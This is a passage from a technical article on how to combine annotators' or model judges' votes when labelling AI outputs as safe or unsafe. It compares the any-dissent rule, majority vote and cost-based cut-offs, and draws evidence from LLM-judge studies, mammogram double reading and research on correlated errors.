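Researchers can check the arithmetic with model judges, at least on tasks where the right answer is known. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive language models grade 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. Each model saw the problem, a correct solution and the candidate proof, and gave a score that counted as a pass or a fail. Human experts' grades served as the true labels. Grayzel compared majority vote with a rule that passed a proof only if all three models passed it, which is any-dissent with a "fail" vote as the flag.

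The precision and recall that Grayzel reports imply that any-dissent failed 93% of the bad proofs and 22% of the good ones, while majority vote failed 84% of the bad proofs and 9% of the good ones. As in the running example, any-dissent failed more proofs of both kinds. It still agreed with the experts on 87.9% of proofs, against 86.3% for majority vote, a difference within the margin of error. Any-dissent did this well overall mainly because 66% of the proofs were bad. If only 5% had been bad and the error rates had stayed the same, any-dissent would have been right on about 78% of proofs and majority vote on about 91%.

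The independence formula overstates both effects here. Based on the three models' separate error rates, it predicts that the any-dissent rule will fail 99.5% of bad proofs and 31% of good ones. The actual rule let through 45 bad proofs, compared with about three under the formula, because the models tended to pass the same bad proofs.

Grayzel noticed the advantage of the all-must-pass rule only while analysing the results, then predicted that it would beat the other ways of combining votes on 600 proofs left out of that analysis. It tied with them. The trade-off recurred on those proofs and on a second benchmark. Proofs that all the models passed were more often good, but the rule passed fewer good proofs.

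Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, looked at larger committees. Six open models each wrote 82 database queries, one per request, and then judged all 492. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible committee of one to six judges and accepted a query only if every member approved it.

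They scored each committee with Youden's J, which here equals the rule's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, approving almost every correct query but also about 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios did slightly better. Committees of four or five approved few wrong queries but also rejected many more correct ones, and the trend continued with six.

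That pattern roughly matches the arithmetic. In the running example, J rises from 0.75 for one annotator to 0.86 for two, then falls to 0.85 for three and 0.77 for five. The small gain from a second or third judge also suggests that the judges share mistakes. Three independent judges who each accept 60% of wrong queries would all accept the same wrong query only 22% of the time, but the best pairs and trios had an acceptance rate for wrong queries "below about 0.6". The choice of models mattered as well as the number, and committees with weaker judges tended to do worse. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority vote, so their experiment can't show whether the same judges would have done better under it.

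### Two readers of a mammogram

Breast screening has decades of data on a similar choice. In many programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether the woman needs further tests. When they disagree, the programme can call her back because one reader recommended it, which is the any-dissent rule with two annotators. It can also ask the readers to reach a consensus or send the case to a third reader for arbitration.

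*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives the separate decisions of two readers for each of 401,682 women in England. Neither reader knew the other's decision. Follow-up showed which women had cancer, so the results of different rules can be calculated from the same decisions.

| Rule | Women with cancer called back (of 6,856) | Women without cancer called back (of 394,826) | Share of call-backs with cancer |
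|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 3,513 (51%) | 17,050 (4.3%) | 17% |
| Either reader | 3,931 (57%) | 22,998 (5.8%) | 15% |
| Both readers | 3,251 (47%) | 9,416 (2.4%) | 26% |

The detection rates look low because the total includes cancers found up to the next scheduled screen, some of which nobody could have seen on the first mammogram. If the readers had made errors independently at these rates, they would have caught 77% of the cancers between them and called back 8.0% of the women without cancer. As with the model judges, combining their decisions added fewer true positives and fewer false positives than independence implies.

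The English programme used arbitration and called back 15,979 of these women. Calling back everyone whom either reader flagged would have added 10,950. The first screen found cancer in 3,539 women, so at most 392 of the extra call-backs could have identified another woman with cancer. For each of those women, the programme would have called back at least 27 women without cancer. This ratio is the same as in the running example by coincidence.

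Results were similar in the larger trial from which Quinn and colleagues drew their data. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports that at least one reader flagged 6.19% of 805,206 women, and that arbitration reduced the share called back to 4.08%, which was below the 4.76% whom the first reader alone would have called back.

Systematic reviews mostly agree that the rule for resolving disagreements determines whether a second reader increases call-backs. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, 2001) reviewed ten cohort studies and found that a second reader detected 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women. With consensus or arbitration, detection rose while call-backs fell. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008)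 pooled 17 studies and found that double reading generally raised both detection and call-backs, but with arbitration call-backs fell by roughly 4–8%.

The fall in call-backs is less certain than these two reviews suggest. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled four later or differently chosen studies and estimated that consensus or arbitration led to 8% more call-backs than a single reader (confidence interval from 1% fewer to 18% more). Whatever the true figure, the either-reader rule must call back at least as many women as any procedure that reviews only the disputed cases and dismisses some of them.

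Some programmes accept the extra call-backs. One Dutch region called back every woman whom either of two radiologists flagged. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screens there. The second reader added 612 call-backs and found 82 more cancers, or about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, which Coolen and colleagues considered acceptable. Of the women the first reader called back, 21% had cancer, compared with 13% of those only the second reader flagged.

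Adding more readers gave diminishing returns in another Dutch study. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) found in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* that a single radiologist caught 64% of cancers and referred 1.24% of women for tests. Adding a pair of radiographers, the specialists who take the images, and referring everyone flagged by either the radiologist or the pair raised detection to 75% and referrals to 1.96%. The share of referred women who had cancer fell from 37% to 28%. Adding a second radiologist then raised detection only to 77% and referrals to 2.04%.

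When Duijm and colleagues looked at the two radiologists alone, referring every woman whom either flagged added only 25 referrals to the 1,448 made after discussion. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, which may have kept disagreements rare. An any-dissent rule for safety labels would lose much of its good and bad effects if annotators saw one another's votes.

Four radiologists reading independently disagreed far more often. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023) report that at least one of the four gave a positive score to 15.6% of 24,301 women in Oslo. A consensus meeting then called back only 3.9%. The readers used different kinds of images, and even "probably benign" counted as a positive score, so the number of readers explains only part of the gap. The readers also knew that a meeting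 would review their positive scores, which may have made them more willing to give them.

### Annotators who know the rule

The calculations above assume that annotators vote the same way whatever rule combines their votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) gave a reason to doubt this in *Convicting the Innocent*, which models a jury that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, and in that case their votes are evidence of guilt. A juror who wants the right verdict may therefore vote guilty despite private doubts. If enough jurors reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict innocent people more often than one that decides by majority.

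Any-dissent labels an output "safe" only if every annotator votes "safe", so an annotator's flag changes the label only when all the others vote "safe". In the running example, an output that only one of three annotators flags has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe, so an annotator who cares only about getting the label right should withhold the flag. Under majority vote, the third annotator's vote changes the label only when the other two disagree. If the third annotator also flags the output, it has a 74% chance of being unsafe, so the annotator has no reason to withhold the flag. Annotators who think a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm would flag more readily under either rule.

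Any-dissent is meant to catch more unsafe outputs, but withheld flags would undo that gain. If each annotator in the example withheld half of their flags at random, the rule would catch 78% of unsafe outputs, slightly fewer than one annotator who reported every concern. It would still mislabel 7.3% of safe outputs.

Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on people or models labelling harmful outputs. The committee experiments can't test it, because Grayzel applied both rules to the same votes, and Ullah and Serwadda only asked each judge whether a query was correct. In breast screening, Coolen and colleagues warn that radiologists might read differently without the "safety net" of a second reader. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues raised the same concern about the English trial. But both warnings are about the presence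 of another reader rather than the rule for combining the readers' votes.

The effect may be weak in ordinary annotation work. Annotators often don't know how a builder will combine their votes, and someone paid per item has little incentive to reason like a juror. Applying any-dissent to votes already collected under another rule also can't change how those annotators voted. The risk is greater for a small expert team that knows a single flag will decide the label. A builder could measure the effect by giving two groups the same outputs and telling only one of them about the rule.

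## When one objection justifies an unsafe label

In the running example, switching from majority vote to any-dissent catches 48 more unsafe outputs but mislabels 1,286 more safe ones. The switch is worthwhile if missing a harmful output is sufficiently worse than labelling a harmless one unsafe. A team that can estimate how much worse it is can work out how many annotators should have to flag an output before it is labelled unsafe.

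### From costs to a cut-off

Let C_miss be the cost of labelling an unsafe output "safe", and C_false the cost of labelling a safe output "unsafe". If an output has a posterior probability *p* of being unsafe, the label "safe" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The expected cost of the label "unsafe" is (1 − *p*) × C_false. "Unsafe" is therefore the cheaper label when

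$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is 50%, which Dawid-Skene uses when it picks the more probable class. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off falls to 10%, so it can be right to label an output unsafe even though it is probably safe. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer security alerts deserve attention.

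Only the ratio of C_miss to C_false matters. Rearranging the formula shows that "unsafe" has the lower expected loss when C_miss / C_false is greater than (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is the number of safe outputs for each unsafe one among outputs with the same votes. The table applies this to the three annotators in the running example.

| Flags out of three | Posterior | "Unsafe" is the cheaper label if a miss costs more than |
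|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | about 2,000 false flags |
| 1 | 3.6% | 27 false flags |
| 2 | 74% | 0.35 false flags |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.005 false flags |

Any-dissent is the right rule here if a miss is between about 27 and 2,000 times as bad as a false flag. Majority vote is better below that range. Above it, labelling every output unsafe is better, even those that all three annotators passed, so there is no point in collecting votes.

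### The cost ratio behind any-dissent

Anyone who adopts any-dissent is judging how serious a missed harmful output is relative to a false alarm, but dataset builders seldom state that judgement as a ratio. *ProsocialDialog* and Leite et al., for example, give reasons for their one-vote thresholds but no numbers.

Some work on related safety decisions puts a number on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator for whom deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, has a worked example that assigns a loss of 100 to a missed violation and 1 to a wrongly blocked action. Both ratios are illustrative rather than measured. At 100 to 1, the cut-off is about 1%, so any-dissent would be right for the three annotators in the running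 example.

An any-dissent rule would be wrong for a larger panel with the same error rates, unless missing a harmful output were even worse relative to a false alarm. This is because each extra "safe" vote makes a lone flag less credible.

| Annotators | Posterior after one flag | Any-dissent needs a miss to cost more than | Flags needed at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 5.6 false flags | 1 |
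| 3 | 3.6% | 27 false flags | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17% | about 600 false flags | 2 |
| 9 | 0.0003% | about 310,000 false flags | 3 |

If a team expands its panel from three people to nine and keeps the any-dissent rule, the minimum cost ratio that could justify the rule rises by a factor of more than 10,000. The figure for nine annotators depends heavily on their errors being independent. If they tend to miss the same harms, eight "safe" votes are much weaker evidence than the table implies.

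The break-even point also depends on prevalence and specificity. With three annotators, it rises from 27 at 5% prevalence to about 140 at 1%, and falls to about 6 at 20%. It also falls to about 6 if prevalence stays at 5% but each annotator wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs instead of 5%. A rule that suits a dataset of adversarial prompts, where harmful replies are common, may therefore be a poor choice for ordinary traffic, even with the same annotators.

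The ratio can also vary from one output to another. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the right cut-off depends on the transaction. By the same reasoning, a builder could let one flag label an output unsafe if it gives instructions for making a weapon, but require two for a crude joke.

### Annotators of unequal quality

If all annotators have the same error rates and every output gets the same number of votes, an any-dissent rule is equivalent to a Dawid-Skene model with a low cut-off for the unsafe label. The two methods can give different labels when error rates vary between annotators.

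Suppose the builder replaces one of the three annotators with a more suspicious one, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. If only the new annotator flags an output, the posterior probability that it is unsafe is 0.7%. If only one of the other two flags it, the posterior is 2.5%. The any-dissent rule labels the output unsafe in both cases. A cut-off on the posterior does so only in the second case if a miss is between about 39 and 143 times as bad as a false flag.

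When a miss counts as 100 and a false flag as 1, the best rule is to label an output unsafe if either of the two original annotators flags it. The suspicious annotator's vote never changes the label under this rule, although that person catches more unsafe outputs than anyone else. Over 10,000 outputs, the rule's weighted error total is about 2,900, compared with about 3,700 for any-dissent and about 3,900 for majority vote. Any-dissent does worse than the best rule because the suspicious annotator's lone flags add 2,572 false flags and catch only 18 more unsafe outputs.

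When panel sizes differ, any-dissent can assign labels that no cost ratio justifies. In the running example, an output that all three of its annotators passed has a 0.049% chance of being unsafe. If six such annotators judge another output and one flags it, the chance is 0.035%. Any-dissent labels the second output unsafe and the first safe, even though the first is more likely to be unsafe.

### Fourteen model judges

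The most detailed test of how many objections a label should need comes from a study of feedback on code. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the comments. Human experts checked the almost 6,000 comments from six of the models. About 7.5% were invalid, meaning they gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

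The judges accepted far too many invalid comments. Most caught fewer than 25% of them, while accepting more than 96% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

Majority voting couldn't fix this and caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges missed most of the errors. Jain and colleagues then tried a "minority veto", a k-of-n rule that counts "invalid" votes as flags. The best version, which required four "invalid" votes out of 14, caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

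They chose a threshold of four because it gave the most accurate estimate of how often each model's comments were valid. Its largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. They needed the human labels to find this threshold, so a team without such labels couldn't have known to choose it.

Their evaluation also measures how well the veto estimates the overall share of valid comments, whereas a safety label has to be right for each comment. In 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the four-vote veto would miss about 52 invalid comments and reject about 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel in the estimated share, but about 94 comments would still have the wrong label.

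Jain and colleagues do not report results for a one-vote veto, but other figures in their paper allow an estimate. The 14 judges unanimously accepted 26–29% of the invalid comments and about 58% of the valid ones, so a one-vote veto would catch 71–74% of the invalid comments and reject up to 42% of the valid ones. Compared with the four-vote veto, it would reject about 11 more valid comments for each extra invalid one it caught. If missing an invalid comment were 20 times as bad as rejecting a valid one, one vote would be a better threshold than four.

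A regression on human labels did better still at estimating the share of valid comments. If 92.5% of a model's comments are valid, and a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, the judge will accept about 94.4% overall. The regression estimates the true share from such acceptance rates, using the human-checked comments to estimate each judge's leniency. With comments from five models checked by humans, its largest error on the remaining model was 1.2 points. With no human labels, its error was 15.8 points, because the fit tended to reproduce the judges' bias.

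The regression estimates only an overall rate, so it can't identify which comments are invalid or supply training labels. It is also unknown whether four votes, or any other number, would suit judges of harmful outputs. Safety judges may be less agreeable than these were, and the harmfulness of a joke about religion is usually less a matter of fact than the correctness of a comment on a program.

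### When nobody knows the error rates

A cut-off on the posterior is reliable only if the annotators' error rates are well estimated, and builders often have poor estimates. If the only evidence on the two annotators who passed an output is that each caught eight of ten unsafe outputs, the break-even ratio for one flag against their two passes could be as low as 4 or as high as 300. A builder who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag can't tell which label has the lower expected loss.

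Any-dissent needs no such estimates. It is also easy to audit, since anyone who questions an "unsafe" label can look up who flagged the output and ask why. A Dawid-Skene label is harder to explain, because it can change when an annotator votes differently on a different output.

Any-dissent also errs towards caution. If the annotators are worse than the builder supposed, the rule mostly adds false flags, which a later check can find by searching the outputs labelled unsafe (1,851 in the running example). Majority vote leaves 52 harmful outputs among the 9,483 labelled safe, where a spot check would probably miss them. False flags still do harm, though, if they lead the finished classifier to block students from reading about propaganda.

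Majority vote can discard a correct objection. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three model judges had to recognise when the evidence on a claim was conflicting. In 27 cases a panel wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, and in 13 of them a single judge had noticed the conflict but was outvoted. The other 14 verdicts were unanimous, so an any-dissent rule would not have helped. These 27 cases include only wrong verdicts, so they don't show how many correct verdicts a lone objection would have overturned.

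*Reasoning Jury* (2026) asked panels of models to find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Majority vote had a precision of 86–93% but a recall of only 38–63%, because judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. Collecting every judge's objections captured most of the benefit of having several judges. A judge who doesn't mention a step may have overlooked it, so silence is weak evidence that the step is sound. The same could be true of annotators who check a long output against a long list of harms, but it is less true when every annotator answers one direct question about a short reply.

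### Sending lone flags to another reviewer

A builder who distrusts both a lone flag and the votes against it can ask another annotator to review the output. In the running example, 1,334 of the 10,000 outputs receive a flag from only one of the three annotators. Suppose a fourth annotator, with the same error rates as the others, reviews those outputs and decides their labels.

| Rule | Unsafe outputs caught (of 500) | Safe outputs labelled unsafe (of 9,500) | Extra votes |
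|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 448 | 69 | 0 |
| Any-dissent | 496 | 1,355 | 0 |
| Any-dissent, with review of lone flags | 486 | 133 | 1,334 |

Review by the fourth annotator keeps 38 of the 48 extra catches and removes about 95% of the extra false flags. If a miss is 27 times as bad as a false flag, reviewing an output is worth about as much as avoiding 0.7 of a false flag. At 100 to 1, it is worth only about 0.2. Above about 127 to 1, even a free review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the fourth annotator, because an output that this annotator clears is still too likely to be harmful to be labelled safe.

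The penalty assigned to a review therefore matters. *SARC* sets a penalty of 5 for passing a decision to a person and 1 for wrongly blocking an action. With those values, review is never the better choice, because blocking the action incurs a penalty of at most 1. But the penalty for review in *SARC* reflects an operator's time while an agent is running. A training label can influence a classifier's decisions on many later outputs, so a wrong label may well be worse than a few minutes spent reading.

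In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, annotators disagreed about whether 143 of 525 model responses were harmful. A fifth rater reviewed the disputed responses and judged 57 harmful and 86 safe. Any-dissent would have labelled all 143 harmful and raised the overall harm rate from 24% to 40%. If the fifth rater was right, the disputed group had about 1.5 safe responses for each harmful one, so any-dissent would be justified if a miss were just over 1.5 times as bad as a false flag, compared with 27 times in the running example. However, agreement between the original annotators was low, with an average kappa of 0.31, so another reviewer might have judged many of these responses differently.

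The extra work can be part of the labelling process from the start. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), two people labelled each comment on a news article, and a third saw only the comments that at least one of them had marked as hateful. The researchers note that a majority label needs the third vote only when the first two disagree.

Checking the items with the closest votes can improve accuracy more than checking the same number at random. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge by majority vote whether computer programs were correct. When the vote was 4–3, Shu ran part of the program's test suite and used the result instead of the majority verdict. Checking these programs, 16.2% of the total, raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, while checking the same number of randomly chosen programs raised it only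 to 82.7%. Running the tests on every program and ignoring the judges raised it to 87.6%. A good enough reviewer may therefore make the original votes unnecessary, although safety teams rarely have anything as reliable as a test suite.

Reviewers also dismiss some correct flags. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 breast screenings in Norway, where a consensus meeting decides which flagged women to call back. Of the 911 cancers found between screenings, 117 were in women whose mammograms had been flagged but dismissed at the meeting. Reviewing only the milder flags may avoid some of these wrong dismissals. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues found that having a third reader review lone flags on low-suspicion findings reduced call-backs without lowering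 the number of cancers detected. A safety team could similarly ask annotators to rate severity, so that it can accept lone flags for severe harm and review the rest.

Reviewing disputed outputs can't recover harm that nobody flagged. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes the same problem in panels of fact-checking models, which look most reliable when every judge accepts the same false claim.

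## When annotators make the same mistakes

Most of the calculations so far assume that annotators err independently, but the model judges and mammogram readers described earlier often made the same mistakes.

The precise assumption is *conditional independence*: once the true label of an output is known, one annotator's vote gives no information about another's. For votes *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and a true label *y*,

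$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n\mid y)=\prod_{j}P(v_j\mid y).$$

This condition rules out only a tendency to make mistakes on the same outputs. Annotators can satisfy it and still agree most of the time, because their labels for an output all depend on its true label.

Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label. It multiplies their error rates to get a posterior, so three flags count as three separate pieces of evidence. It also estimates those error rates from how often annotators agree, so shared mistakes make annotators seem more accurate than they are. The any-dissent rule doesn't estimate error rates, but its advantage in sensitivity shrinks if annotators miss the same harmful outputs.

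### Why errors coincide

Annotators can make the same mistakes because they share guidelines. If a policy told them to flag any slur and didn't mention quotation, three careful people would all flag a history lesson that quoted a slur from propaganda. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four language models judge whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Annotators who all read the same wording could all be swayed by it.

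*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a related problem. Three language models judged 84 items that one model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if errors were independent. One possible explanation is that the written criterion clearly pointed to an answer that differed from the human label, so every model that followed the text was marked wrong.

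Language models can also make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping data, and *JABER* (2026) lists shared model families and prompts as further causes. The extreme case is a panel of one model asked several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in such panels on a test of which response follows an instruction better. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation were typically off by less than one point.

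Annotators who have nothing in common can still miss the same outputs if some are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of all unsafe outputs are blatant and every annotator catches them, while the other half are veiled and each annotator catches 60%. Each annotator's sensitivity is still 0.80. Even if three annotators judge every output separately, all three will miss the same 3.2% of unsafe outputs, four times the 0.8% that the independence formula gives.

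### Three annotators who sometimes share a judgement

Suppose the three annotators in the running example give the same verdict on a random half of the outputs and vote independently on the other half. The shared verdict has the same error rates as any one annotator's verdicts, so each annotator's accuracy is unchanged.

Any-dissent's sensitivity is now 0.896, the average of 0.80 and 0.992, and its false-flag rate is 9.6%, the average of 5% and 14.3%. The table gives the results for 10,000 outputs.

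| Rule | Annotators' errors | Unsafe outputs caught (of 500) | Safe outputs labelled unsafe (of 9,500) | "Unsafe" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dissent | Independent | 496 | 1,355 | 27% |
| Any-dissent | Shared half the time | 448 | 915 | 33% |
| Majority | Independent | 448 | 69 | 87% |
| Majority | Shared half the time | 424 | 272 | 61% |

When annotators share judgements, majority vote misses more unsafe outputs and raises more false flags, with its false-flag rate going from 0.7% to 2.9%. Any-dissent raises fewer false flags than before, but it misses 52 unsafe outputs instead of four. However large the panel, any-dissent can't catch more than 90% of unsafe outputs, because on half of them all the annotators share a single judgement.

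The posteriors change in a less obvious way. The last column of the next table shows what Dawid-Skene would estimate if it were fitted to a very large number of these partly shared votes.

| Flags out of three | Posterior if errors are independent | True posterior with shared judgements | Dawid-Skene's posterior with shared judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
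| 2 | 74% | 74% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 58% | 99.98% |

A unanimous flag is now weaker evidence of harm than two flags out of three, because it may be a single judgement counted three times, whereas a split vote can only occur when the annotators judged the output separately. Real annotators don't always either copy completely or judge independently, so a unanimous flag will usually still be stronger evidence than a split vote, though weaker than it would be if all three judgements were independent.

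Dawid-Skene goes wrong because the annotators' frequent agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. It would estimate a sensitivity of 0.94, a specificity of 0.98 and a prevalence of 6.9%. With only three annotators, the model has enough unknowns to fit these votes perfectly, so the builder would see no sign of the error. With a fourth annotator, the votes would provide 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so the builder could check whether the independence assumption fits.

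Shared mistakes also narrow the range in which any-dissent is justified. A miss must still be at least 27 times as bad as a false flag, but the upper limit falls from about 2,000 times to 165 times, because outputs with no flags are 12 times as likely to be harmful as the independence model implies.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey sampling expresses the loss of information as a smaller number of independent votes. If *n* annotators' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, the *effective number of votes* is

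$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, but if the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)φ̄. The effective number is the size of an independent panel whose average would have the same variance. It falls from *n* with no correlation to 1 with perfect correlation. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/φ̄, so a correlation of 0.5 limits any panel to two effective votes. The three annotators who share half their judgements have about 1.5 effective votes.

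The number describes an average of votes, so it doesn't determine how well any-dissent will work. Under that rule, two independent annotators would catch 96% of unsafe outputs and mislabel 9.8% of safe ones. The three annotators who share judgements mislabel almost as many safe outputs (9.6%) but catch only 89.6% of unsafe ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Two datasets tested natural language inference, in which the models judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label was treated as the true one.

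On the first dataset, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

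Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the models had made errors independently, at the same rates. On the first dataset, the simulated panel was right 94% of the time and the real one 72%. Grouping items by how much people disagreed about them explained only about 7% of this gap. Hard items therefore don't seem to be the main cause, although items that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people.

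Dawid-Skene did little to close the gap between majority vote and the independent result. On the first dataset it scored 70.7%, below majority vote. On the third it scored 89.5% against majority vote's 88.7%, which closed 10.5% of the gap. Weighting the models by their known accuracy helped even less. A third method, which chose weights from the correlations between the models, closed 20.6% of the gap on a separate test of judging which response is better, but did worse than majority vote on one of the inference datasets. Kohli therefore estimates that stable methods can close at most 11% of the gap.

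Using models from different developers didn't make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and a panel with one model per developer had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. On the 51 items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Human labels were also correlated, but less than the models' labels were. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item carried as much information as four to six independent labels, which suggests that adding a person to a panel contributes more information than adding another model.

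### The same measurement on toxic comments

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) took the same measurement on toxicity, which is closer to judging harm than language inference is. They had 32 language models judge 1,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites. At least 50 people had rated each comment, and the paper used the majority rating as the true label.

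The 32 models were worth 1.68 effective votes, compared with roughly two for a different panel of 32 on language inference. The formula puts their average error correlation at about 0.58, so even an unlimited number of similar models would provide only about 1.7 votes. Li and colleagues sampled equally from five levels of toxicity, which gave them many more borderline comments than ordinary traffic contains, so the correlation could be different on a more typical sample. The comments were also written by people, so the result may not carry over exactly to harmful outputs from chatbots.

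Li and colleagues started with a panel of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. On every dataset, at least one swap increased both the accuracy of the majority vote and a separate measure of the panel's diversity. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, but they largely duplicated one another. When they chose swaps for diversity, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points, and finding those swaps required labelled examples.

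### Harm that every annotator passes

If every annotator votes "safe" on a harmful output, it has the same votes as thousands of harmless ones. Majority vote and any-dissent both label it safe, and Dawid-Skene ordinarily does too. In the example with shared judgements, 8,637 of the 10,000 outputs receive no flags, and 52 of those are harmful.

*JuryProbe* measured how often models make the same mistakes in fact-checking. Three small language models judged claims in which someone had changed a number or a name. Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number, 3.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all accepted 3.1% of those with a changed name, 18 times the expected rate. In the example with shared judgements, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 13.

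The experiment also included a version of any-dissent, which accepted a claim only if all three models did. With changed numbers, this cut the share of false claims accepted from 43% under majority vote to 20%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 58% to 27%. Sending only disputed claims for checking left the same 20% of false claims, because all three models had accepted them.

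Random checks did better on these unanimous errors. When the models rechecked a random sample of about half the claims against a trusted source, the share of false claims that passed unanimously fell from 20% to 10%. Checking every claim that a majority had accepted removed all the unanimous errors. On scientific claims, a basic search tool that often failed to find the right evidence still cut unanimous errors from 10 in 190 to at most two, but the panel then accepted only about half as many true claims.

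A safety team could likewise have someone review a random sample of the outputs that every annotator labelled harmless. In the shared-judgement example, the reviewer would have to read about 166 of these outputs for each harmful one, and notice harms that the panel overlooks. A team judging a veiled threat may also have no source to consult, as fact-checkers do, and may have to rely on a more expert reader.

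There may be better ways to choose items for review. Ba and colleagues repeated judgements after changing the order of the answers or the instructions. They combined the resulting changes in judgement with other signs of uncertainty into a risk score that needs no true labels. In one case, all the models agreed on a wrong answer, but the score marked it as risky because their preferences shifted when the order changed. Among items on which at least 80% of models agreed, the score identified errors better than the alternatives did on all five benchmarks. An error that persists through every change of wording would still be hard to find this way.

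A blind spot is easier to deal with when only one annotator has it. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which covers the psychological safety of chatbots, warns that averaging scores can let one lenient model hide the most serious failures. An any-dissent rule avoids this as long as another annotator flags those failures.

### Modelling the dependence

Some newer methods try to estimate shared errors instead of assuming that annotators err independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of annotators that measures how strongly their votes go together. If these terms are the same for safe and unsafe items, the result is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant votes. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about whether the item is safe. The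 paper gives an example with three annotators in which assuming independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even when the error rates used for each annotator are correct.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden causes that affect many annotators at once, such as a preference for long answers. One version of the method separates links between particular annotators from patterns shared by the whole panel, and treats the strongest shared pattern as the item's true quality. Another version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts items into four groups by whether they are good and whether the hidden cause is present, then estimates how each annotator votes in each group.

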